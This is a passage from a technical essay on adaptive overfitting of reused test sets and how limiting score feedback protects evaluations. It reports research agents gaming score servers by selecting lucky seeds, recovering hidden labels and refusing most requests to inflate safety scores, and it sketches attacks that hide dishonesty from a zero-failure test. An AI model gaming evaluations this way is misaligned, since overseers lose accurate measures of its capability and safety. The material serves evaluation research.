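The prize competition is stricter. According to ARC Prize, participants in 2025 saw standings from the semi-private set during the contest, but the winners were decided on the private set, and participants had to hand over their solutions before seeing their final scores. The ARC Prize rules for 2026 likewise require participants to publish their code before receiving official scores from the private set. A participant therefore can't use a private score to improve the entry that received it. For an earlier trial contest on ARC-AGI-3,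 ARC Prize set a limit of one submission and scored only about ten of the best entries for prizes.

### Nine agents with unlimited scores

The study by Wen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in April 2026, shows what happens without a cap. The task was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a researcher tries to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. It stands in for a future where people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong model had about 4 billion parameters and the weak one about 0.5 billion, and both predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

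The score was the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on the correct labels. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23.

Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting idea. They posted their findings to a shared forum and exchanged code through a common store. The experimenters had removed the correct labels from the workspaces, so an agent had to send its predictions to a remote server, which returned the score. The agents could submit predictions an unlimited number of times.

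The best method reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Without the different starting ideas, the agents soon settled on similar methods and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

The 0.97 may overstate the agents' real performance, because it was measured on a heavily reused holdout. The agents chose their methods by the same test scores that the experimenters reported. Some of the search exploited chance directly. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this. Some agents also recovered a few of the test labels from the scores.

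The score's scale makes such luck look larger than it is. For example, if the weak teacher and the fully trained model differed by 20 percentage points in accuracy, one point gained by luck would add 0.05 to the score.

The experimenters then tried the two leading methods on other kinds of data, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code, which Anthropic says is twice the human result. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. The experimenters also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training systems, and it improved results by half a point, which was within the noise.

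The mathematics result is strong evidence that the best method's success was more than luck, because luck on one set of chatbot answers would not carry over to another subject. But the experimenters would have needed a fresh sample of chatbot answers of the same kind to measure how much 0.97 overstates the method's score on new ones. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the agents worked for 800 hours, which is more than two people could work in a week.

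Wen and colleagues considered limiting submissions and found that it helped little. A cap suppressed the exploits only when it was very tight, at around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of search. Under any cap the researchers thought practical, the agents rationed their submissions and the same exploits reappeared. They don't give results for each cap in the post, so we can't tell how sharply the exploits declined or how much real progress a tight cap would have prevented.

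Some of the exploits on their list would work under any cap. On the mathematics data, for instance, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and could use that pattern without asking for a score. The finding is more informative about exploits that depend on scores, such as picking lucky starting points.

That part of the finding is less surprising if we count bits. Ten exact scores on the honesty test would carry about 110 bits, slightly more than 100 verdicts would. An agent limited to ten submissions can therefore still get a lot of information, especially if it does most of its searching offline and saves its submissions for close decisions. The nine agents also shared their findings, so a separate allowance for each would have given the group nine times as many submissions.

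The post doesn't report a test of coarsened scores, so we don't know whether the agents would have exploited the server less if it had returned rounded scores or only "improved" and "not improved". One bit is enough to tell which of two random starting points was luckier, so coarsening alone might not have stopped that exploit. A limit on improvements would have restricted how often it could succeed. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, a joint budget of only 24 bits, and their agents still made good progress on ordinary machine-learning tasks. Nobody has yet run the weak-to-strong experiment under such a budget.

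### How often agents ask for a score

Other agents have been much more restrained when nothing limited them. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026), whose scoring tool the previous section described, flagged only 4.4% of runs as likely hill-climbing. Its counts also show how much demand there was for scores. The table gives the results for Qwen-122B and Step-3.7-Flash, in that order.

| Task | Test items | Average calls per run | Runs with five or more calls | Runs flagged |
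|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redshift of galaxies | 20 | 4.6 and 4.0 | 21% and 19% | 9.7% and 14.6% |
| Astronomy questions | 152 | 1.7 and 2.0 | 8% and 13% | 0.1% and 1.5% |
| Classifying DNA sequences | 613 | 3.0 and 2.2 | 22% and 19% | 2.5% and 1.0% |
| Folding of RNA | 300 | 1.7 and 1.9 | 9% and 9% | 2.8% and 4.0% |

Most runs called the tool once or not at all. Leaving out the flagged runs hardly changed the average results. On the three tasks where a specialist scientific model could help, Qwen-122B closed 92% of the gap to that model's performance either way, and the share for Step-3.7-Flash fell from 89% to 88%.

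The two studies are compatible. These agents had between 5 and 20 minutes to finish a scientific task, while Anthropic's had days to raise a single score. An evaluator should expect demand for scores to grow with the time available and the reward for a higher score, so low usage in short runs doesn't justify leaving long runs uncapped.

Judging by the counts, a cap on calls would barely restrict most agents. A limit of four calls would have left between 78% and 92% of runs unaffected, depending on the model and the task. But it would have given weak protection on the redshift task, because that test has only 20 galaxies and its score can take a great many values. The evaluator would need more galaxies or a coarser score for any cap to help much on that task.

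## Why do heavily reused test sets often overfit less than the bounds allow?

Researchers have used some public test sets far more than any reasonable bit budget would allow. ImageNet's validation set, which has long served as a test set, has 50,000 images, so an exact score on it carries up to 15.6 bits. After about 9,200 evaluations, the margin from counting transcripts passes 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) reports that tens of thousands of papers have used ImageNet, and each may involve many evaluations. Researchers who checked in 2019 found little adaptive overfitting by human submitters, although the voting attack could have made the scores worthless long ago.

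### New tests for old image models

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. They took new images from the same sources and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. This gave them 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, on which they tested models from a decade of research. Every model scored lower than on the original test:

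| Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 points |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |

Sampling error explains only about one percentage point of the drop on ImageNet. The rest could come from adaptive overfitting to the original images or from a difference between the old and new images. To separate the two, Recht and colleagues compared early and late models. The ranking of the models barely changed, and each extra point on the original test went with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.11 on the new ImageNet test. The later, more accurate models therefore lost less than the early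 ones. If tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because they came from more years of tuning on the same test.

Recht and colleagues think their new images were slightly harder. They built three versions of the ImageNet test, which differed in how often crowd workers had picked each image as an example of its class. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version closest to the original and by 3.2 on a version limited to images that at least 70% of workers had picked, but rose by 2.1 on one with the most frequently picked images. A detail of the labelling procedure can therefore move scores by about 14 points without any test reuse.

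The slopes above 1 are weaker evidence than they look, because a classifier already close to 100% loses fewer points on a harder test. Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that accounts for this by giving each image a difficulty and each classifier a skill. If the new images are harder but equally varied, every classifier's accuracy should fall by the same amount, measured in standard deviations of a normal distribution. For the seven CIFAR-10 classifiers they list, the fall is between 0.42 and 0.47, with no trend from the weakest to the best. On ImageNet it is 0.32 for the two oldest classifiers and between 0.34 and 0.36 for the six newer ones. Tuning may therefore have inflated the newer ImageNet scores by about one point of accuracy, although a slightly different spread of difficulty in the new images could produce the same difference.

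Tuning might also have lowered every model's score by roughly the same number of points. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't rule this out, because doing so would require a new test set drawn from exactly the same distribution as the old one.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions come close to that design, because Kaggle randomly splits each test set between the public leaderboard and the private final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

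The most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores rose together and stayed nearly equal on average. The organisers of the exception confirmed that their split had not made the two parts of the data comparable. Two more competitions had large gaps between public and private scores among the top 10% of submissions. One had about 4,000 items from only seven people, and the other had a public set of 90 items. In the remaining competitions, the gaps were typically under one point.

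Public and private scores were close even in some competitions with many submissions. A speech recognition competition had 24,263 submissions and a public set of 3,171 items, so the bound for exact scores is far above 100 points. Yet the top submissions scored about a point better on the private data than on the public data. In an insurance competition with 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public items, the top submissions scored about a point worse on the private data.

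Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how likely each gap would be if it came only from splitting the items at random. Improbably large gaps were most common in the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first submission. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern, so there was probably some. But on a test with 200,000 items, even a tiny gap is improbable, and many submissions used the same software, so they probably had errors in common.

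Kaggle participants also have a reason to avoid overfitting, because private scores decide the prizes. Someone who only wants a high score on the reused test has an incentive to overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team that overfit the public leaderboard in a physics competition about the Higgs boson, which had close to 2,000 participants. The team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its public results showed a sharp peak that its private results lacked, and it fell from first place to eighth in the final ranking. Overfitting a Kaggle leaderboard is therefore possible, but most participants seem not to do it.

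### Similar models leave less room for luck

One explanation is that different models make many of the same errors. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers are highly similar in this way, and showed in theory and by experiment that this similarity allows a test set to be reused more times before models overfit to it.

Reusing a test set causes less overfitting when the models are similar, because chance can affect the gap between two models' scores only on items where their results differ. Suppose a submitter sends 200 models to the honesty test, each with a true score of 90%. If their errors are independent, each pair disagrees on 18% of prompts, and the best measured score will be about 1.8 points too high. If each pair disagrees on only 4%, the excess falls to about 0.9 points.

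Similar models can still differ in accuracy. Two classifiers that agree on 85% of images can be up to 15 percentage points apart, as Mania and colleagues point out. They also note that more accurate models allow more reuse of a test set, so overfitting may become harder as a field advances.

The evaluator can't count on models being similar, though, because that depends on what people submit. For example, the guessing models in the voting attack disagree with each other on half of all items. Mania and colleagues leave open whether models are as similar outside image classification. Arora and Zhang also object that the improved bound assumes models make independent mistakes on hard items, which is difficult to check.

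### Submitters who don't use every score

The bounds in earlier sections hold even for a submitter who makes the best possible use of every answer. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, study submitters who use the answers less fully. Some have a recency bias and can't make full use of old information. Others have an anchoring bias and give more weight to what they learned first. The resulting bounds depend on the strength of the bias and range from the fully adaptive case to that of models fixed in advance. The paper's definitions also cover some standard optimisation methods, including gradient descent in various settings.

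The voting attack gains more when the submitter remembers more past scores. With 200 scores on the honesty test, it gains about 10 points. A submitter who could use only the ten latest scores would gain about 2, no matter how many models had been scored earlier.

Arora and Zhang find this hypothesis about researchers interesting but doubt that anyone can test it. They add that it doesn't show how to avoid or detect overfitting. It is also little reassurance about AI agents, which can log every score and consult the full log before each submission.

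Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers as a group may behave like Blum and Hardt's Ladder, responding mainly to results that set a new record. Suppose 10,000 models produced 20 records on ImageNet, and later work depended only on which models set them. Identifying those 20 models would take about 205 bits, and the margin on 50,000 images would be 3.8 points. Publishing the exact accuracy of each record would raise the margin to about 6 points. Real researchers also learn from their own unpublished failures, so the true number of bits is larger. Recht and colleagues say their experiments give little reason to prefer this explanation over the alternative that ordinary training methods produce only a limited range of models.

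### Rip van Winkle's Razor

Arora and Zhang instead count the bits needed to describe the final model, regardless of how researchers found it. If k bits are enough, the model is one of at most 2^k, and the union bound covers all of them. Even if researchers saw thousands of scores along the way, the bound doesn't get looser as long as the description stays the same length.

Arora and Zhang measure the shortest description that would let an expert referee reproduce the result. This description doesn't need to list the model's parameters, because anyone with the training data can run the same training method from a new random start and get a similar model. A modern network has millions of parameters, and listing them would make the description too long for the bound to be meaningful.

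They define the referee by two conditions:

- The referee is *informed*, knowing everything that anyone knew about the field when the test set was created.
- The referee is *unbiased*, knowing nothing that anyone has discovered since.

The name comes from the story of Rip van Winkle, who falls asleep for many years and wakes to a changed world. The proof works because the referee has also been asleep and knows nothing learned from the test. Such a referee will turn each description into the same model whichever items the test contains, so the list of 2^k models doesn't depend on the test.

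For ImageNet, the referee knows only what was known by 2012. Momentum was already a standard technique, so the description can just say "Train with momentum 0.9". Batch normalisation was invented later, and researchers may have adopted it partly because it did well on ImageNet, so the description has to spell it out, which takes about 100 bits.

Arora and Zhang try two rates for counting the bits in English text. They use either 1 bit per character, based on how well language models can compress ordinary writing, or 10 bits per word, enough to choose from the 875-word vocabulary of a simplified English used in aircraft maintenance manuals. They turn equations and network designs into diagrams of connected operations, then count the bits needed to list the operations and connections. The main chain of layers in ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier, takes 86 bits. The training method has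 to work from at least half of all random starting points. A researcher who kept the luckiest of 1,024 starting points would have to specify which one it was, which would take another 10 bits.

The upper limit on the true error rate is the value of p that solves

p = p̂ + √(2 ln 2 · p(1 − p) · (k + log₂(C/δ)) / n),

where p̂ is the measured error rate, k the description length, C the longest description allowed and δ the accepted risk. The factor p(1 − p) makes the margin narrower when errors are rare, like the sharper inequality for right-or-wrong scoring used in earlier sections. Arora and Zhang set C to 5,000 bits and δ to 5%. They apply the formula to top-5 error, which counts a classifier as wrong only if the correct label is not among its five best guesses:

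| Model | Measured error | Description length | Upper limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 to 1,032 bits | 7.4% to 9.5% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 to 980 bits | 8.1% to 10.4% |

The shortest descriptions come from measuring English by the character and assuming that the referee knows AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. AlexNet's designers had developed it on an earlier ImageNet dataset, and their paper was due before the contest began, so their methods may not depend on the 2012 test. If the referee doesn't know AlexNet, the descriptions grow by roughly 300 to 530 bits.

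These limits are much better than the guarantee from counting every score, which is useless here. Mania and colleagues estimate that models had gained about 17 points of top-5 accuracy since AlexNet, so with a margin of 3 to 5 points, most of that progress must be real if the bit counts are right. But the margin is too wide to show that ResNet-152 is better than DenseNet-264, because their measured errors differ by only 0.8 points.

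The method needs a large test. If a model scored 90% on the 2,000 items of the honesty test and had a 426-bit description, the formula would guarantee only that its true score is at least about 63%.

The bit counts also depend on judgments about what an expert in 2012 knew and could build from a page of notes. Arora and Zhang wrote the descriptions themselves, and no such expert is available to test them.

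### Describing a strategy in 32 tokens

AI agents make it possible to test a version of the idea, because an experimenter can start a fresh agent that has no record of an earlier run. Bertran and colleagues did this alongside the one-bit experiment described earlier, using the same eight datasets and agents that received ordinary numerical scores. The test had three stages:

1. An "explorer" agent developed models for up to several hundred rounds. The experimenters saved each new best model as a checkpoint.
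2. A "compressor" agent read the explorer's logs and wrote instructions of at most 64 or 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A "reproducer" agent received only those instructions, the training data and some starter code. It had no scores to guide it, and the experimenters told it not to search for better settings.

The instructions could be very dense. One for a language model began with the number of layers and the width of the network, then listed the other settings in abbreviations that only a specialist would recognise.

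With 32 tokens, the reproducer matched the explorer on 38 of 41 checkpoints, the same total as with the longer instructions. All three failures came from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In a separate test on a language model with about 30 unusual settings, 16 tokens were enough to maintain performance, but it fell sharply with 8, when the batch size and other important details no longer fitted.

The definition of a match was generous, since a reproduced model passed if its score was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms. On the sentiment task, the one-bit runs ended at about 94%, so anything above roughly 90% would have passed, and even agents with no instructions reached 91%. The census task had the same problem. The plots give better evidence on those tasks, since the reproduced models stayed close to the explorer's at nearly every checkpoint.

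The strongest result comes from the gene-expression data. Agents without instructions were right about 62% of the time, while the one-bit runs ended at about 75%. Passing therefore required information from the instructions, and all four checkpoints passed. Bertran and colleagues also generated this dataset artificially, which avoids a problem with public benchmarks. On a benchmark such as CIFAR-10, the reproducer is not an unbiased referee in Arora and Zhang's sense, because its language model has probably learned from years of papers by people who tuned their methods on that benchmark.

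### How much the short instructions guarantee

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. If the instructions have at most B tokens from a vocabulary of size V, there are at most V^(B+1) possible messages, and the margin is

√(((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 items, the bound is 19.6 points at 95% confidence. On the 2,000-item honesty test, it would be 31 points. The same inequality gives 4.7 points after seven improvements on the one-bit ladder with 5,000 items.

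The margin is so wide because it allows for every possible string of 32 tokens, including nonsense. Bertran and colleagues suggest weighting messages by their probability under a language model, so that likely instructions would count as fewer bits. The margin would fall to 5 points on 5,000 items only if the whole message carried at most about 31 bits, or one bit per token. Densely abbreviated instructions probably carry more than that.

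The guarantee also applies only to the reproduced model. The explorer's model depended on hundreds of scores, and a short summary of it doesn't remove that dependence. If the two models perform equally well, this is evidence that the explorer's strategy was simple and its success real, but it doesn't give the explorer's score a confidence interval.

### Can short instructions detect overfitting?

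If a high score depends on details of particular test items, a fresh agent given only short instructions shouldn't be able to reproduce it. Bertran and colleagues tested this on the runs mentioned earlier, in which agents could see the validation items. On some tasks they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 items for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels. The agents soon began training on the validation items.

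The experimenters then gave reproducers instructions of up to 128 tokens and flagged every checkpoint where the explorer beat the reproduced model by more than 5%. They flagged all 38 checkpoints where the explorer scored more than 10% better on the validation items than on fresh data, and 6 of the other 64.

| | Failed to reproduce | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted checkpoints | 38 | 0 |
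| Other checkpoints | 6 | 58 |

This is a good result for a simple test, but the agents overfitted severely by copying information from the items, which a hidden test is designed to prevent. A submitter to a hidden test sees only the scores. An agent that gained 2 points by choosing the luckiest of many similar models would fall well inside the 5% allowance and go undetected. If overfitting were also less common, affecting one checkpoint in 20, nearly two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

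### Overfitting in automated search

The reassuring evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle concerns people, who can try only so many ideas. Automated methods have a mixed record. Many of them search for hyperparameters, the settings of a training method such as its learning rate, and keep whichever settings score best on validation data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) named overfitting in this process "overtuning". As Bertran and colleagues summarise it, the paper's reanalysis of a large body of results found that overtuning was common but usually mild. Sometimes, however, the search chose settings that did worse on new data than the defaults or the first settings it tried.

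A search can pick its winner largely by luck when the real differences between settings are small compared with the sampling error. Suppose an automated search tries 1,000 settings on the honesty test, with true scores near 90% that typically vary by 0.3 points. If the sampling errors are independent, the winner's measured score will be about 2.4 points above the average setting, but only 0.4 points of that will be real. If the default was already half a point better than average, switching to the winner will usually make the model slightly worse. Human researchers more often compare ideas with large effects, so sampling error determines fewer of their choices.

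Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, saw signs of this in AI agents that designed training data and rewards for language models. The agents received scores from one benchmark, while the experimenters hid several others until the end. These scores rose over successive experiments, but the later gains did not always come with better results on the hidden benchmarks.

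In a task to choose mathematics training data, the visible benchmark was a contest with only 30 problems. The best strategy solved 17 of them, compared with 13 for a random choice of data, and also gained almost 6 points on average across four hidden benchmarks. Much of the progress therefore carried over. Results were less consistent in a task to design a reward. One set-up scored higher than another on the visible benchmark, 52.4% against 50.2%, but lower on a hidden set of mathematics problems, 42.0% against 46.4%. A simple baseline reached 46.8% on that hidden set. The first set-up did better on a different hidden contest, solving four of 30 problems instead of one. The hidden benchmarks contained different kinds of problems from the visible one, so such differences may not all be due to adaptive overfitting.

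Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, report a more successful case. One agent rewrote another research agent's code 99 times over eight days, and the system kept a rewrite only if it raised the second agent's average grade on private data. The second agent never saw those data, but the rewriting agent could read the grades of all earlier versions, so the private grade was a reused score. The system kept seven rewrites, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778.

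Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agent on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection. The final version beat the original on all four and matched or exceeded an agent that human engineers had developed over two years. This is strong evidence that the rewrites were real improvements. However, the final version, from step 85, did better than the one from step 47 on only two of the benchmarks and worse on the other two. Srikanth and colleagues expected some unevenness because the private grade averages over very different tasks. Chance may also explain part of it, because two of the benchmarks used only three runs per task and a third used three runs of a single task.

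## What does limited feedback leave unprotected when the metric measures safety?

Limiting feedback keeps the measured score close to the true score, but it can't ensure that a model with a high true score is safe.

If the grader on the honesty test marks an answer as honest whenever it contains no false statement, a model that replies "I can't help with that" to every prompt scores 100%. It would also score 100% on 2,000 fresh prompts, so its measured and true scores agree and every guarantee in the earlier sections holds. But the model is useless and no more honest than before. A submitter needs only a single "pass" to learn that refusing works.

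Adaptive overfitting fits a model to the particular items in the holdout, so its score falls on a fresh sample. A shortcut such as refusing requests raises the score on every item of the same kind, so testing on a fresh sample won't expose it. To find a shortcut, an evaluator has to measure something else, such as how often the model helps with harmless requests.

### Shortcuts on a single benchmark

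The experiment on ten kinds of bad behaviour, described in the first section, produced several examples. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report what happened when they scored agents on only one benchmark (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Anthropic, August 2026).

One team tried to prevent prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. On the benchmark the team optimised for, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that it made the model worse.

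Three more teams of eight agents each worked on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Each team optimised a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Each team's winning method changed the average score on the measures that team had not optimised by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

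Refusing more requests was an effective way to raise the safety score. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the trained model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. A tighter feedback budget would not have prevented this, because a model that refuses nearly everything will also score well on fresh items from these benchmarks.

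The prompt-injection result is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method was specific to the surface features of one benchmark. But the agents saw exact scores, and the study's benchmarks averaged only about 200 items, so some of the gain could also have come from overfitting to those items. Testing the method on fresh items from the same benchmark would have separated the two explanations, because only the gain from surface features would have remained.

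### Four layers of testing

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues tested each method in several ways to guard against shortcuts. The experiment covered ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

| Layer | What the agents learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five safety benchmarks | A score for each, and a combined score | The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap |
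| Check on general capability | Pass or fail | All ten reported methods passed |
| Hidden benchmark | Nothing | The top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures |
| Behavioural audit | Nothing | The chosen method beat the untrained model in almost every comparison |

The combined score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed. It fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve, so a shortcut had to improve all of them to score. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged over several runs, while human researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result for sycophancy was near the bottom of the range, at 26.4%.

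These are the best scores from roughly 150 methods, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases them upwards. For three benchmarks of 200 items, we estimate that the best average score would be about 5 points too high if 150 equally good models were right about half the time and their errors were independent. That would look like closing 11% of the gap. Similar methods make many of the same mistakes, so the real bias was probably smaller. Luck could explain a noticeable part of a 26% result but very little of a 96% one. Counting bits gives no useful guarantee here, because 150 exact scores on each of three such benchmarks can carry more than 3,400 bits.

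A method could lose about 10 points on part of the capability check and still pass. The check used 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following tests. A method failed only if its whole 95% confidence interval on one of these three sets lay below the untrained model's interval, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five cases. Each drop was small enough to pass, but chance is unlikely to explain why all ten methods scored lower.

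The experimenters used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it became a validation set for that choice. This does little harm, since picking one of three methods reveals at most 1.6 bits. A more serious limitation is that for power seeking and privacy, the hidden benchmark was another part of a benchmark that the agents had optimised, so a shortcut that exploited the format could have worked on the hidden part too.

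The behavioural audit, Petri, was the most independent layer. An auditor model invented new scenarios and talked to the trained model for up to five turns, and a judge scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. The experimenters did not use these scores to select anything in the main experiment. However, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge, so the judge may have missed the same problems the auditor failed to look for.

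For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different places on the leaderboard. Lower audit scores are safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top of the leaderboard | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard. Gains in the upper half may have been partly luck or specific to the benchmarks, or they may have been real improvements that the audit was too imprecise to detect. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because they audited only four methods for each failure. The lowest-ranked method for deception had a positive benchmark score but did worse than the untrained model in the audit.

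In later runs on larger models, the agents optimised the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent check. Refusal was again the main shortcut. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission had a combined score of 48.0 but failed the refusal check, and the best submission that passed scored 21.6. Of 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed that check.

A different kind of test doesn't always expose a shortcut. Some shortcuts that Wen and colleagues' agents found also worked on data from outside the original distribution.

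### Zero failures in 2,000 prompts

Some safety failures should almost never happen. An evaluator then hopes to see none at all and wants to know how high the true failure rate could still be. If a model fixed in advance is dishonest on a share p of all prompts, its chance of giving no dishonest answers on n test prompts is

(1 − p)^n ≤ exp(−pn).

On the honesty test, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.15%, so zero failures rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

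After b bits of feedback, the final model comes from a list of at most 2^b models, under the same assumptions as before. By the union bound, the chance that any model on the list has a failure rate above p and still shows no failures is at most 2^b · exp(−pn). Setting this equal to the accepted risk δ and solving for p gives

p = (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The limits in the table are all at 95% confidence. Those for zero failures come from this formula, and those for five failures come from the sharper inequality for right-or-wrong scoring that Bertran and colleagues use. The last column shows how much dishonesty a submitter can hide on average with the attack described below.

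| Bits revealed | Highest true failure rate after no failures | Highest true failure rate after five failures | Failure rate the attack can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15% | 0.6% | none |
| 10 | 0.50% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 26 | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 4.5% | 1.8% |

When a test finds zero failures, the upper limit on the hidden failure rate p grows linearly with the number of feedback bits b, while the ordinary error margin grows with √b. The exponent in Hoeffding's inequality contains the square of the error, so doubling the error takes about four times as many bits. For zero failures on n prompts, the exponent is pn, so doubling p takes only about twice as many. Each bit adds ln 2/n to the limit, or 0.035 percentage points on 2,000 prompts.

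After 100 bits of feedback, the limit is still far below the ordinary margin of 13.5 points. But the feedback increases the limit by a factor of 24, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary margin. An evaluator that needs to rule out rare failures therefore has a stronger reason to limit how many bits it reveals.

An attack shows that the growth is real. Suppose the evaluator reports only whether a model gave any dishonest answers. As in the first section's example, the submitter sends in variants that are each dishonest on a different topic, here one of 2,000 equally common topics. The holdout misses any given topic with a probability of about 37%, so 100 verdicts reveal about 37 uncovered topics. A final model that is dishonest on all of these shows no failures on the holdout, although it is dishonest on 1.8% of prompts, about half the limit that the formula gives.

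If a developer's models usually show no failures, an evaluator can reveal fewer bits by closing the test after the fifth fail. A hundred verdicts then carry at most 26 bits, the same limit as closing after the fifth pass. The attack above would use up its five fails after about eight submissions.

Even so, showing that a failure rate is very low requires a large test. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no feedback and 72,000 after 100 bits of feedback. A rate of 0.15% would mean 1,500 dishonest answers in a million conversations like those in the test.

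These limits apply only to the kinds of situations the test covers. Anthropic notes that some failures may be so rare or so new that no benchmark for them exists. Finding no failures on the honesty test can't show how a model behaves in situations that the test's prompts leave out.

### What a pass can hide from developers

A developer who sees only "fail" can't tell whether the model lied about its sources, hid a mistake or agreed with a false claim, and each may need a different repair. A "pass" can also hide a rare failure that has become more common. A model that is dishonest on one prompt in 100,000 shows no failures on the honesty test 98% of the time. If an update makes dishonesty 20 times as common, the updated model will still show no failures about 67% of the time.

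A higher average can also hide a new problem. Suppose an update raises honesty from 90% to 93% on 1,900 of the prompts but lowers it from 90% to 60% on the 100 prompts about medicine. The total rises by 27 honest answers, so a one-bit ladder returns "improved".

The same kind of error can occur in medical software. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, has issued guidance on software that marks abnormalities in scans. The agency warns that two products with similar error rates may mark different structures, which could change how well they work in practice. It recommends comparing the marks themselves as well as the overall rates.

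An evaluator can guard against some hidden losses without revealing more bits by making a pass depend on several conditions. For example, it could require that the overall score improves and that no category gets significantly worse, and still report only one verdict. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) allows for such conditions when a regulator approves updates to medical software. The developer learns less from a failure, because any of the conditions could have caused it. Small categories also remain hard to measure. With 100 medical prompts, a score near 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

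Feng and colleagues also found a way to make one-bit approvals less strict. Ten updates, each approved or rejected, create a tree of 1,023 possible tests, so dividing a 5% risk of approving a bad update equally among them would leave about 0.005% for each. Their method instead passes an approved update's share of the risk on to later tests. A developer who expects every update to succeed can use the whole 5% on the first test, and each approval passes it to the next. But after one rejection, nothing is left for further tests, so a more cautious plan would hold some back. In their experiments, methods of this kind approved substantially more good updates than a standard correction while still controlling the risk of approving bad ones.

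### Detailed feedback from an open test set

Withholding detailed feedback can slow safety work. In Yen and colleagues' experiment, critiques helped models far more than bare failure messages did. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents closed 23.3% of the gap on sycophancy when they could read one another's findings and 17.1% when they could not. Each condition had only one run, so this difference may be chance. If feedback helps developers find dangerous behaviour, an evaluator that withholds it could protect its score but leave models less safe.

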